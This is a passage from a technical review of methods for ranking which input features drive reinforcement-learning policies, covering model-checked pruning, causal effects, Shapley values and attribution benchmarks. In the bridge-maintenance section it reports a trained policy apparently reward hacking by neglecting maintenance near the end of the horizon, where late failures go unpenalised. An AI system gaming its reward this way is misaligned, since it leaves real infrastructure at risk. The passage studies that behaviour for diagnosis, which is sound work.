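A follow-up did cut several inputs together. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, ranked features by how strongly their input neurons' activity correlated with that of other influential neurons. They did this separately for the 12 states relevant to finishing one trip and the 206 relevant to finishing two. They then used pruning as a check:

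| Property | Top-ranked features | Probability after cutting them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One trip finished | Fuel, x-coordinate of the destination, trips completed | 0 |
| Two trips finished | Passenger's destination, trips completed | 0.25 |

Both probabilities were 1 before the removal. The 0.25 makes sense because later passengers have four possible destinations, so an agent that can't see the destination will be right a quarter of the time.

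The check supports each group of features as a whole, but not every feature in it. For example, the number of completed trips is 0 until the first trip ends. If the network receives this number unscaled, cutting the input changes nothing during that trip, so this feature can't have contributed to the drop for one trip. Cutting the features one by one would have revealed this, and cutting some low-ranked features would have shown whether the ranking separates important inputs from unimportant ones.

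### Two rankings for the platelet agent

The platelet study comes closest to a full ranking of features for each of two properties. The agent observes eight features, five of which count the units in stock by days left before expiry. The full model has 1,684,220 states, and the chain for stockouts has 5,209.

| Input cut | Change in probability of a stockout | Change in probability of a full store |
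| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock with five days left | +1,048% | −3% |
| Stock with four days left | +883% | +22% |
| Stock with one day left | Slight fall | +37% |
| Pending order | 0 | 0 |

The freshest stock ranks first for stockouts, and the oldest stock ranks first for a full store. Removing the freshest-stock feature slightly lowers the chance of a full store. The percentages are relative to each outcome's original probability, so the two columns are on different scales. An increase of 1,048% takes the probability of a stockout from 2.9% to about 33%, while an increase of 37% takes the probability of a full store from 1.05% to about 1.4%.

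The study suggests that the policy ignores the pending order because it has learned to get enough information from the stock. A simpler explanation is that the pending order adds no information in this model, because each order arrives as fresh stock before the agent places the next one. When the agent chooses, the pending order is therefore either 0 or equal to the freshest stock, depending on whether the model resets it.

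But permutation ranks the pending order as the most important feature in some states, and the chain reaches the first of them after 9.5 steps on average. Permutation can insert values that never occur when the agent places an order. It also scores the intermediate states, where the model draws the day's demand and the agent has no choice. Either could explain the difference, and in both cases the permutation score would be misleading about real orders.

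### The sepsis study

The sepsis model has 717 states and 25 treatments, each combining one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The chain also has 717 states, but 35,045 transitions, compared with 112,821 in the full model. Gross first trained the agent to copy the best policy the model checker found. During further training, a shield replaced any action that was not optimal.

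The formulas describe how this policy treats patients. Under it, 21.6% of patients survive without receiving any treatment, 54.1% receive the maximum dose of fluid without vasopressors at some stage, and 10.3% receive the maximum dose of both.

Removing the input for the fluid given in the previous four hours reduced survival more than removing any other input. Permutation also ranked this feature first in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy mainly continues or adjusts the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and so might fail where past doses relate differently to the patient's condition.

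Two different tests give good evidence that the network depends heavily on the dose reading, but they don't show how the network uses it. Each state stands for a cluster of similar patients and has its own average dose, so the network could use the dose to identify the cluster and look up a suitable treatment. If the inputs were unscaled, a dose in hundreds of millilitres could also outweigh a reading such as blood pH, which stays near 7.4. Raising and lowering the dose reading while keeping the rest of the state fixed would show whether the recommended dose rises and falls with it.

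No feature can have a pruning score above 0.242, the gap between the best and worst possible survival in the model, because the altered network is still a policy in that model. Cutting an input can't improve survival either, because the trained policy is already optimal for it. The platelet policy, however, is far from optimal, and cutting some of its inputs lowered the probability of a stockout.

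### The bridge-maintenance study

The *COOL-MC* study of bridge maintenance (March 2026) uses gradients and altered readings instead of pruning and permutation. An agent maintains three bridges for 20 years on a budget that refills every four years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). The full model has 156,579 states, and the chain for the main property has 27,856. The probability that a bridge fails is 3.55% under the trained policy and 0 under the best policy.

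The first three columns below come from the study. The last multiplies the gradient by the feature's range, as a rough correction for units.

| Feature | Range | Mean gradient | Gradient × range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 0–20 | 2.53 | 50.6 |
| Year within budget cycle | 0–3 | 2.41 | 7.2 |
| Condition of bridge 1 | 0–9 | 2.09 | 18.8 |
| Remaining budget | 0–10 | 1.46 | 14.6 |
| Condition of bridge 2 | 0–9 | 1.28 | 11.5 |
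| Condition of bridge 3 | 0–9 | 0.88 | 7.9 |

A technical feature that marks the first step ranks last. If the network receives these numbers unscaled, the correction moves the year within the budget cycle from second place to sixth. The three conditions share a scale, so the correction doesn't change their order.

The study finds that the policy favours bridge 1. When only bridge 2 is in poor condition, the condition of bridge 1 has a larger gradient than that of bridge 2 (1.43 compared with 1.11). When only bridge 3 is in poor condition, bridge 3's condition ranks sixth. This pattern is worrying, but it concerns the action and doesn't show how much the bias adds to the risk of failure.

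The study measured effects on that risk by altering what the policy observes and recomputing the property. When it reduced the condition of bridge 1 to three levels, the probability of failure fell only from 3.547% to 3.542%. The policy therefore doesn't need a precise reading of the bridge's condition, but it may still need the feature, since the three levels still separate a good bridge from a bad one.

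The year had a much larger effect. When the year given to the policy was always one of the last four, the probability of failure rose to 7.535%. The study interprets this as reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a gap in the reward. Maintenance lowers the reward, but a bridge failure after year 20 does not. The recomputed probability supports the claim that the policy allows more risk near the end, which the year's large gradient alone could not have shown.

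### Known models and growing chains

These results are exact only for the model. The sepsis model reflects treatment between 2001 and 2012 and reduces patients to 716 clusters, and the bridge study uses artificial transition probabilities. The paper argues that a small model can still help to debug a policy trained elsewhere, because a fault such as the bias toward bridge 1 belongs to the policy and may appear in similar environments. That is reasonable for finding faults, but the probability of failure in the model is weak evidence about real bridges.

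The number of states also grows quickly as features or possible values are added. Building only the induced chain helps more in some tasks than in others, removing over 99% of the platelet model's states but none of the sepsis model's. In the 2022 paper, the obstacle task on a 10 × 10 grid had about 1.08 million states, and the full model exhausted the memory of a laptop with 8 GB. The induced chain had a million states but only a quarter of the full model's transitions, so it fit in memory. On a 12 × 12 grid, where the chain had nearly 3 million states, the check failed.

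Simulation avoids storing the whole chain, but *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (2025) notes that search-based testing lacks formal guarantees and needs extensive simulation.

Pruning also requires a new chain for every feature, and further chains to detect features that can replace one another. Testing every subset of the platelet agent's eight features would take 256 chains, which seems feasible at about 5,000 states each, but the sepsis agent's 47 features would require about 140 trillion chains.

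### Readings the network never saw

A constant reading of 0 may be unlike anything in training. No living patient has a blood pressure of 0, for instance, so a network's response to that number may reveal little about how it normally uses blood pressure. Even if 0 is a normal value, it is only one of several possible replacements.

The bridge study shows how much the replacement value can matter. It fixed the reading for the year within the budget cycle at each of its four values in turn and computed the probability of using up the budget. That probability is normally 1.17 in a million. It falls to 0.14 in a million when the reading is fixed at 0, as pruning would do, and rises to 4.89 in a million when the reading is fixed at 2. The sign of the feature's score therefore depends on the replacement value, although all these probabilities are tiny.

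Permutation can combine real feature values into states that never occur. The 2022 paper offers an alternative that avoids choosing a single replacement value. For each state, the program collects every action the policy would take for any value of the feature within a given range. The model checker then finds the highest and lowest probability of the property when the agent may take any of these actions. If the two are close, the feature's exact value within that range hardly matters for the property. If they are far apart, the feature may still matter little in practice, because each extreme assumes that the agent always takes whichever of these actions pushes the probability furthest in that direction.

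## Causal influence when features affect one another

So far, speed and gap in the driving example have each changed while the other stayed fixed. Suppose instead that every extra metre per second shortens the gap by 2 metres. Driving 5 metres per second faster then raises the probability of braking by 0.05 through the speed reading and by 0.20 through the gap, which is 10 metres shorter, for a total of 0.25. Speed ranked below the gap before, but now ranks above it, because a 10-metre change in the gap scores 0.20.

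Computing such totals requires a model of how the features affect one another.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations that state how each variable gets its value. In the definition used by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, it has four parts:

- the variables that the model explains, here the state features and the action
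- unobserved influences from outside the model, which we can call noise
- a function for each explained variable, which computes its value from other variables and noise
- a probability distribution over the noise.

Drawing an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function uses it gives the causal graph.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. Variables that depend on X may change, but the causes of X do not. For example, holding a match to a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room, even though high readings normally come with warm rooms.

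### Direct and total effects

Take a boat whose autopilot observes the strength of a side wind, S1, and the boat's sideways drift, S2. The wind causes drift, and the action is a steering correction:

S2 = 2 × S1 + noise

action = 0.5 × S1 + S2

If S1 rises by 1 and S2 stays fixed, the action rises by 0.5. This is the direct effect of S1. If S2 changes with S1, S2 rises by 2, so the action rises by 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. This is the total effect.

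| Feature | Direct effect | Effect through the other feature | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 (wind) | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| S2 (drift) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Drift ranks first by direct effect. An engineer worried about faulty sensors needs this ranking, because a one-unit error in the drift reading changes the steering twice as much as the same error in the wind reading. Wind ranks first by total effect, which is the ranking for someone who wants to know how the steering would change if the wind itself got stronger. Gradients and small changes to the inputs measure direct effects on the action.

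In a linear model, a feature's direct effect is the same whatever values we hold the other features at. In other models it can depend on those values, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) distinguishes two cases. For the controlled direct effect, the user chooses the values, while for the natural direct effect, we use the values the other features would have had without the change. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because the untreated patient takes no aspirin, but its controlled direct effect is not zero if we fix the aspirin at a normal dose. If we nudge one of an agent's readings and leave the others at their present values, we get the natural direct effect.

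### Measuring total effects from a log

*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) estimates total effects from a record of the trained agent's behaviour. The user supplies the arrows of the causal graph, and the method learns the functions.

1. Fit a function for each variable that predicts it from its direct causes, and assume that the noise is simply added to the result.
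2. Recover the noise in the present state by subtracting each prediction from the actual value. If S1 is 1 and S2 is 2.3, the noise in S2 is 2.3 − 2 = 0.3.
3. Change one feature by a small amount δ. Raise S1 from 1 to 1.1, for example.
4. Propagate the change with the noise held fixed. S2 becomes 2.2 + 0.3 = 2.5, and the action rises from 2.8 to 3.05.
5. Divide the absolute change in the action by δ, which gives 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues average the scores for +δ and −δ.

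Keeping the noise fixed makes the explanation local, so it describes this state under the same random events, such as a gust of wind or an unlucky card, rather than an average over all possible events.

The noise cancels out in the boat example, but it matters when the functions are curved. Wang and colleagues compare their score with saliency, meaning here the response to nudging one input, on known functions. With their numbers, the functions are:

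S2 = 2 × S1 + noise

S3 = −V + noise

action = S1 − 2 × S2² + 3 × S3 + noise

The policy doesn't observe V. In the state they examine, S1 is 0.5 and S2 is 0.86. For a very small δ, their formulas give these scores:

| Variable | Causal score | Saliency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | 5.88 | 1 |
| S2 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| S3 | 3 | 3 |
| V | 3 | None |

S1 ranks first by the causal score and last by saliency. Because the scores are absolute values, they don't show that the direct effect of S1 is +1 while its total effect is −5.88. The noise in S2 is −0.14, and if we had set it to zero instead of recovering it, S1 would have scored 7. The comparison assumes that both methods use the exact functions, so it shows that they measure different quantities, but not how accurately either quantity can be learned from data.

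According to Wang and colleagues, the two scores agree for a feature if it doesn't affect other features, the policy is deterministic and there is no noise. These conditions are stricter than necessary. In the table, the two scores agree for S2 and for S3 even though every function includes noise, because added noise cancels when we subtract the old action from the new one. With additive noise, it is enough that the feature doesn't affect others. The Lunar Lander results fit this, since the scores differed only for the craft's two coordinates and its angle, the features with arrows to the leg sensors.

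In a simulated irrigation task, the method also scored rainfall, which the policy doesn't observe but which raises humidity. Wang and colleagues report that the method scores humidity higher than saliency does, because humidity also affects crop weight. But under their published equations, the path through crop weight changes humidity's effect on the action by only 5% at most in the state they show, for any irrigation between 0 and 1.

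### Earlier states and actions

Wang and colleagues score the influence of past features and actions by chaining copies of the model, one for each time step, all with the same functions. They change a feature or action at an earlier step and propagate the change through the chain to the present decision.

They tested this on Blackjack, where the agent observes its total, the dealer's visible card, and whether it holds an ace that can count as 11. The agent can draw another card or end its turn by sticking. The noise in the total is the value of the card drawn, so holding the noise fixed means dealing the same cards again.

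Changing the player's total by one point usually didn't change the decision, so most scores for the action were zero. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the change in the action value Q. For the decision at step 4, the player's total and the dealer's card each had about the same score at every earlier step. This is expected because an extra point at step 1 is still there at step 4, and the dealer's visible card never changes.

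The scores of earlier actions rose towards the last step, which Wang and colleagues explain by saying that distant actions generally matter less. But every earlier action in that game must have been a draw, and the only alternative, sticking, would have ended the agent's turn and left no decision at step 4 to influence. The learned functions still return a number for the impossible history in which the agent sticks and then acts at step 4.

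### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) combines interventions with Shapley values. To compute v(C), they set the features in C to their current values by intervention, let the other features respond, and average the model's output. In marginal averaging, the other features don't respond to the values set for C.

Suppose that in the boat example S1 and the noise both average 0, and that S1 is now 1 and S2 is now 2.3. Setting only S1 gives an average action of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Setting only S2 gives 2.3, because changing the drift doesn't change the wind. With both set, the action is 2.8. The causal score of S1 is therefore ½ × (2.5 − 0) + ½ × (2.8 − 2.3) = 1.5.

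| Kind of Shapley value | S1 (wind) | S2 (drift) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Causal | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Causal, with causes always revealed first | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The wind gets credit for its effect through drift only in the order where the wind comes first, because it can't change the drift once the drift is set. Asymmetric Shapley values, in the last row, use only orders in which causes precede their effects, so the drift gets credit only for the 0.3 that the wind doesn't explain.

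Heskes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature. If the model uses only the temperature, marginal values give the same explanation for a winter day and an autumn day that are both 13°C. Causal values also reflect that 13°C is warm for winter. The asymmetric version gives more credit to root causes but does not satisfy the symmetry axiom. In one of their examples, two interchangeable inputs each score 0.25. Declaring that one precedes the other changes the scores to 0 and 0.5, even though neither input affects the other.

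In a software manual, "interventional" can refer to either causal or marginal values. Janzing and colleagues justify marginal averaging as an intervention on the algorithm's numerical input, while Heskes and colleagues intervene on the feature in the world.

### A robot arm and a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares the two types of Shapley value on a real robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The state has eight features: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. The policy outputs a movement for each joint and a command to open or close the gripper.

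The causal version needs an ordering of the features. The researchers put the target angle first, then the joints, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle. They explained three moments:

- While the arm pushed the lever, causal values gave more credit to the joints, and marginal values gave more to the two distances. Both gave the gripper opening little influence on the joint movements.
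- When the gripper grasped the lever, the lever's angle had the lowest causal score overall. Its marginal score was higher.
- While the arm pulled the lever, the two distances made up more than half of the total marginal score for three of the four actions. Causal values again favoured the joints.

Remman and colleagues conclude that causal explanations can agree better with human intuition. The shift of credit from distances to joints is reasonable, because moving the joints changes the distances. But this shift also follows from the ordering they chose, and they had no known influences to compare the scores with.

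The paper calls the low score for the lever's angle at the grasp curious, since the agent must know where the lever is to grasp it. It suggests that some of the angle's credit went to features earlier in the ordering. The ordering may also be wrong at that moment, because a single ordering can't represent influence that changes direction during the task. Before the grasp, the lever's position affects the arm's, because the agent moves the arm to where the lever is. Once the gripper holds the lever, moving the arm turns it.

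The software imposed further errors. It required the target angle to have a place in the ordering, although that feature has no causal connection with the others, and it treated the joints as a cause of the gripper's opening. Both methods gave the target angle similar scores, so its place in the ordering probably did little harm.

### From the action to other objectives

The same intervention works for any objective. The procedure is to change the feature, let the other features respond, let the policy act on the new state, and compute the objective. For a future outcome, the procedure continues through the chained model to the end of the period.

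In the driving example, going 5 metres per second faster raises the risk of running out of fuel by 0.10 through fuel consumption. It also raises the probability of braking by 0.25, which adds 0.025 to the risk. The total increase is 0.125, compared with 0.105 when the gap stayed fixed. Having 0.3 litres less fuel still raises the risk by 0.30, so fuel remains the top-ranked feature.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which ranking features by their influence on the action gives the opposite order to ranking them by their influence on the action value, Q. The reward is 100 × S2 + action × S1, and the best action is 1 if S1 is positive or zero and −1 if it is negative. Only S1 affects the action, but S2 has 100 times as much influence on the reward. They recommend using scores for the action by default, with scores for Q as a supplement.

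*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a recent survey with experiments, uses the next state as the objective. It learns a model of the environment and scores each feature by the average absolute slope of the next state with respect to that feature. The pole's angle ranked first in Cart Pole. Horizontal position ranked first in Lunar Lander, which the survey attributes to the need to land in the right place. But the formula includes neither the reward nor the landing pad. In flight, a lander's horizontal position has little effect on anything except its own next value, so it probably scores high because it carries over from one step to the next.

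Part of an effect may pass through the agent's later decisions. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) measures how much does so when an action is changed. In its simulated sepsis case, a clinician and an AI system treat a patient together and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. Of this effect, 45.6% passes through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and 54.4% through the patient's condition.

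The two parts don't always add up to the total if we measure each alone. For Pearl's patient, neither the aspirin nor the drug does anything alone, but together they work. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore measure the direct effect on the patient's condition by what would be lost if it were removed while the decisions still changed. For this patient, that loss is the whole cure, and they add it to the effect of the changed decisions alone, which is 0. The same split for a state feature would separate the two ways that speed raises the risk of running dry, by 0.10 through burning fuel and by 0.025 through braking.

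Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also intervene on actions. They add random disturbances to a policy's actions, record the effect on the total reward, and learn a simplified causal model that responds similarly. They use this model to find biases and failure modes in policies for a pendulum and a table-tennis robot. Because the disturbances are random, the method does not have to infer the effects of actions from passive records, but it does not rank the features of a single state.

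### The graph may be wrong

Wang and colleagues assume that the user knows the arrows or can learn them from data. Data alone may not be enough. In the boat example, let S1 and the noise follow independent bell curves with variance 1. Three different graphs can then produce exactly the same records of S1 and S2:

| Causal graph | Total effect of S1 | Total effect of S2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1 affects S2 | 2.5 | 1 |
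| S2 affects S1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 0.5 | 1 |

S1 ranks first in only one of them. Some algorithms can find the direction of an arrow if the noise isn't Gaussian or the functions are nonlinear. Knowledge of the task can also settle the direction. For example, we know that drift doesn't cause wind.

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns the graph automatically for ordinary prediction models. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes the links that statistical tests don't support, and works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. In one test with artificial data, smoking and stress raised both coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of 0, while KernelSHAP, which uses marginal averaging, gave it 1.95.

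Ng and colleagues multiply each feature's score by its estimated effect on the real outcome, so a feature with no such effect gets 0 even if the model relies on it. For coffee and cancer, 0 is the right score for the real effect but may be wrong for the model, which could have learned to use coffee as a predictor. Applied to an agent's estimate of risk, this method would hide the agent's reliance on features that don't affect the risk, which is a fault an engineer might be looking for.

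### Hidden causes

Ng and colleagues also assume that no hidden variables influence the data. If this is false, the data can make the better treatment look worse, as in an example from Bareinboim and colleagues. Doctors give treatment B to the youngest 80% of patients and treatment A to the oldest 20%. Age also affects recovery, but the records leave it out. With one choice of numbers, nobody on treatment A recovers and 37.5% of those on treatment B do. Yet 40% would recover if everyone received treatment A, compared with 30% if everyone received treatment B.

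This matters for ranking features because past treatments are often part of a patient's state, as in the sepsis models. A causal model learned from such records could get the sign of the previous dose's effect on survival wrong, and more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that the causal effect generally can't be determined from the observed variables without further assumptions or information.

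An artificial agent's policy acts only on its inputs, so if the log contains all of them, no hidden cause can distort the estimated effect of a feature on the action while the other inputs stay fixed. One can also use the policy network itself instead of learning a copy of it. Hidden causes can still distort the estimated causal links between features and from features to outcomes, and therefore the total effects.

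### Features that cannot change alone

In Wang and colleagues' collision-avoidance task, a car observes its distance from the start, X, and its distance to the end of the road, D. The policy uses D to decide when to brake. Saliency gives X a score of 0, while the causal method gives X and D the same peak score, 0.502, because its causal graph has an arrow from X to D.

Wang and colleagues consider this more meaningful, since the car's position determines how much road is left. But D is the length of the road minus X, so both numbers describe the same position, and the only way to change D without X is to move the end of the road. If the arrow went from D to X instead, the same method would score X at 0. A single score for the car's position would avoid this arbitrary choice of the arrow's direction.

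Other features can change separately and affect one another only over time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in a Markov decision process, features don't affect one another within the same time step. They still add arrows between features within a step, because changing one feature alone can produce an impossible state. Such an arrow represents an effect that has already happened. If the wind has only just risen, the boat isn't drifting faster yet, and the immediate change in steering is 0.5 per unit of wind. If the wind has been stronger for a while, the drift has responded and the change is 2.5. The user therefore has to specify when the feature changed as well as by how much. The chained model can represent this directly by changing the wind at an earlier step and letting the drift build up.

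## Checking a ranking against known influence

We know the true influences in the boat example because we wrote its equations. We don't have such equations for a trained agent, so checking a ranking requires another source of ground truth. Researchers can compute exact values under a given definition of influence, plant a feature that the agent has to use, or change features in a simulator and observe the effects.

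### Exact values for a given definition

Beechey and Şimşek tested how well FastSVERL approximates exact Shapley values in a small Mastermind game, taking the definition of those values as given. In the road-sign example, the arrow's exact score is 5 or 2.5, depending on the kind of averaging. A program that reproduces either number would pass this kind of test, so the test doesn't help anyone choose between the two.

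Exact values can still reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Beechey and Şimşek also trained the explanation networks while the agent was still learning. When they updated the networks only once or twice per agent update, the error jumped when the agent's play improved sharply, because the scores still described an earlier version of the agent. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed fairly low. Training the networks on the agent's old experience also gave larger errors than training on fresh play, even after they reweighted the old data to resemble the final policy.

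### Planted features

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents for three Atari games to imitate an expert agent. They added a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen, which encoded the expert's most likely action. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random values in those pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, highlighting the hint pixels when they encoded the expert's action.

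This is a good test of whether a method can find a feature that matters, but Greydanus and colleagues didn't separately measure how much the agents used the hints. The rest of the screen also predicts the expert's move, so an agent could have learned to play without the hints. Scrambling them during play would have shown whether the agent's score depended on them.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier benchmark for image classifiers. Its pictures of dogs and birds had backgrounds that always matched the label, and the correct explanation was supposed to highlight only the background. But a classifier could also get high accuracy from the animal alone, so an explanation that highlighted the animal wasn't necessarily wrong.

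Zhou and colleagues designed their test so that the classifier has to use a feature they planted. They gave photographs of two similar bird species random labels, then altered only the photographs with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark. Since the birds no longer predict the label, a classifier that ignores the alteration should get only about half the photographs right. One that gets over 95% right must be using the alteration, so nearly all the attribution should fall on the region where it appears. They count that region in the unaltered photographs too, because the absence of a watermark also indicates the label.

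Of 100 classifiers, 70 passed the 95% mark. None of the five saliency methods consistently put nearly all its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution there. The regions covered 40% of the image, so a random map would put 40% in them.

The same design would work for an agent. Suppose a lamp at a fork is red or green at random, and the destination is on the left when the lamp is red and on the right when it is green. If nothing else reveals the correct side, an agent that turns correctly much more than half the time must be using the lamp. The lamp should then rank first for the agent's choice of turn. This test shows whether a method finds the lamp, but not whether it ranks speed, tilt and height correctly, because their true influence remains unknown.

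### Measuring influence in a simulator

A simulator makes it possible to measure the influence of every feature:

1. Save the state in question and choose a step for each feature, such as 0.3 litres less fuel.
2. Run the policy many times from this state and average the objective. If the objective is a risk, the average is the share of runs that end in failure.
3. Change one feature by its step, let the agent observe the new value, and run the policy the same number of times.
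4. Subtract the first average from the second.
5. Restore the saved state and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next feature.
6. Sort the features by the absolute size of the differences.

In the original driving example, where speed doesn't affect the gap, the differences in the risk of running out of fuel would approach 0.30 for fuel, 0.105 for speed and 0.02 for the gap. With 1,000 runs from each state, the standard error of a difference is about 0.022, so the measured effect of the gap could easily be zero or negative. With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.007.

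Using the same random numbers in both sets of runs gives the same precision with fewer runs. Both runs in a pair then need the same basic amount of fuel to reach the filling station, and the shorter gap changes the outcome in about 2% of pairs, always for the worse. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is only 0.004. The reduction in runs is usually smaller in longer tasks, because the two runs become less alike once the agent acts differently.

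The intervention used to check a ranking must match the kind of influence the ranking measures. For example, a score that measures the effect of hiding the fuel gauge is correctly 0 if the agent ignores the gauge. Draining the tank in the simulator could still change the result, which would make that score look like an error.

Moving each of Lunar Lander's six continuous features up and down gives 13 starting states, including the original. At 1,000 runs per state, explaining one state takes 13,000 runs. Anyone who can do that many runs can use the measured ranking as the explanation. Faster methods are needed where there is no simulator or no time to run one, as with hospital patients. Testing these methods in a simulator helps determine whether they can be trusted in those settings.

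### Scoring the order

Suppose the measured order of four features is A, B, C, D and a method returns A, C, B, D. Kendall's rank correlation compares the two orders pair by pair. Four features form six pairs, and the orders agree on every pair except B and C, so the correlation is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Identical orders score 1 and reversed orders −1. The method also gets one of the top two features right, since it lists A and C instead of A and B.

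The order B, A, C, D has the same correlation of 0.67 but puts the correct two features in the top two places, so it is more useful to someone who will look at only two.

A correlation of 0.67 is weak evidence if it comes from a single state. Of the 24 possible orders of four features, four score at least 0.67, so a random order does this well one time in six. A fair test should average over many states and leave out pairs whose measured effects are too close to tell apart, because swapping them isn't clearly an error. The signs need a separate check, because a method could put all the features in the right order and still get the direction of every effect wrong.

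### Fidelity scores without ground truth

Most comparisons of attribution methods alter the features that a method ranks highest or lowest and check how much the network's output changes, rather than measuring true influence. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard set of such tests. Four of its environments have numerical features: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, Flappy Bird (12 features) and a commercial basketball game (520 features). Breakout and Pong use images.

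The benchmark has four fidelity scores and one stability score. Two of the fidelity scores measure how often the agent keeps its action after the test sets the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked features to 0. The other two measure how much the output changes when the test adds a little random noise to those features. All four combine results for different numbers of altered features. The stability score compares the largest relative change in the explanation with a small relative change in the state.

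These are the results for Lunar Lander:

| Method | Action kept, top features zeroed (lower is better) | Action kept, bottom features zeroed (higher is better) | Output change, noise in top features (higher is better) | Output change, noise in bottom features (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 | 2.646 |
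| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.988 | 4.321 | 2.623 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.203 | 0.614 | 5.963 | 4.317 | 3.134 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.930 | 4.375 | 2.800 |
| LIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 | 2.871 |
| Blur method | 0.382 | 0.353 | 4.847 | 5.528 | 4.878 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.953 | 5.169 | 6.408 |

Xiong and colleagues' TabularSHAP trains decision trees to copy the agent's actions and computes SHAP values for the copy. Two tests that alter the lowest-ranked features are meant to show whether a method correctly identifies unimportant features. TabularSHAP does best when the test sets these features to 0, while LIME does best when the test adds noise to them. The two tests' rankings of the seven methods have a Kendall correlation of only 0.14.

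Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's middling results in the noise test to the weak theoretical basis of perturbation tests. But setting a feature to 0 is also a perturbation, and often a larger one. In Cart Pole, for example, an angle of 0 means that the pole is upright, so setting the angle to 0 gives the agent a false reading instead of removing the information.

The Cart Pole results show that the two kinds of test can conflict. TabularSHAP had the best score of any method, 0.960, for preserving the agent's action when its lowest-ranked features were set to 0. But adding noise to those features changed the output more (0.522) than adding noise to its highest-ranked features (0.452), the opposite of what a good ranking should produce.

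In Flappy Bird, the agent does nothing about ten times for every flap. For all of the seven methods except TabularSHAP, zeroing the highest-ranked features preserved the action more often than zeroing the lowest-ranked ones, the reverse of what an accurate ranking should produce.

The comparison also favours methods with signed scores. Xiong and colleagues sorted the features both by raw score and by absolute score, then reported whichever result was better. The blur method and SARFA return no negative scores, so both sorts give the same order and these methods could not benefit from the choice.

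A method can easily be stable without being correct. One that returned the same scores in every state would have an instability of 0, the best possible value, but a good local explanation may need to change abruptly, such as when one of the lander's legs touches the ground.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, test whether an explanation is enough to predict what the agent does. In Pac-Man, the test works like this:

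1. For each piece of food, compute its attribution to every possible move and note the move with the highest score.
2. Let the pieces of food vote for their moves, giving closer pieces more weight.
3. Check whether the winning move is the one the agent made.

Chen and colleagues define agreement as the share of correct predictions. In a version of the game where the network receives the positions of objects directly, occlusion reached an agreement of 0.68 and SARFA 0.65. Integrated gradients reached 0.29 and plain gradients 0.27, barely better than guessing among four moves. When the input was a screen image, the methods' scores were much closer together, and none exceeded 0.33 in Pac-Man, Space Invaders or Breakout.

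The vote affects the result as much as the scores do. If the agent turns to avoid a ghost, a vote among pieces of food may predict the wrong move even if every score is right. A method can also predict moves correctly without describing the network. A program that simply labeled each piece of food with its direction from Pac-Man might predict many moves, because Pac-Man often heads for nearby food.

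Chen and colleagues also measured influence more directly by altering all the features at a given distance from Pac-Man and checking whether the agent's action changed. Distant features had very little effect, although distant food scored high on some attribution maps.

Without ground truth, a fidelity score measures how well a ranking predicts the network's response to one kind of alteration. None of these studies compares several attribution methods against the measured effect that changing each feature has on an objective other than reward, such as crash risk. So they can't show whether the direction of risk, the gradient of a risk critic or Shapley values would come closest to the true order.

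### Deleting features

Deleting a feature usually means replacing its value, and the resulting input may be unlike anything in the network's training data. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the replacement matters for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They deleted patches of each scan in the order given by a saliency map and recorded the area under the curve of the network's confidence. A lower area is better, because confidence should fall quickly when the important patches are deleted first.

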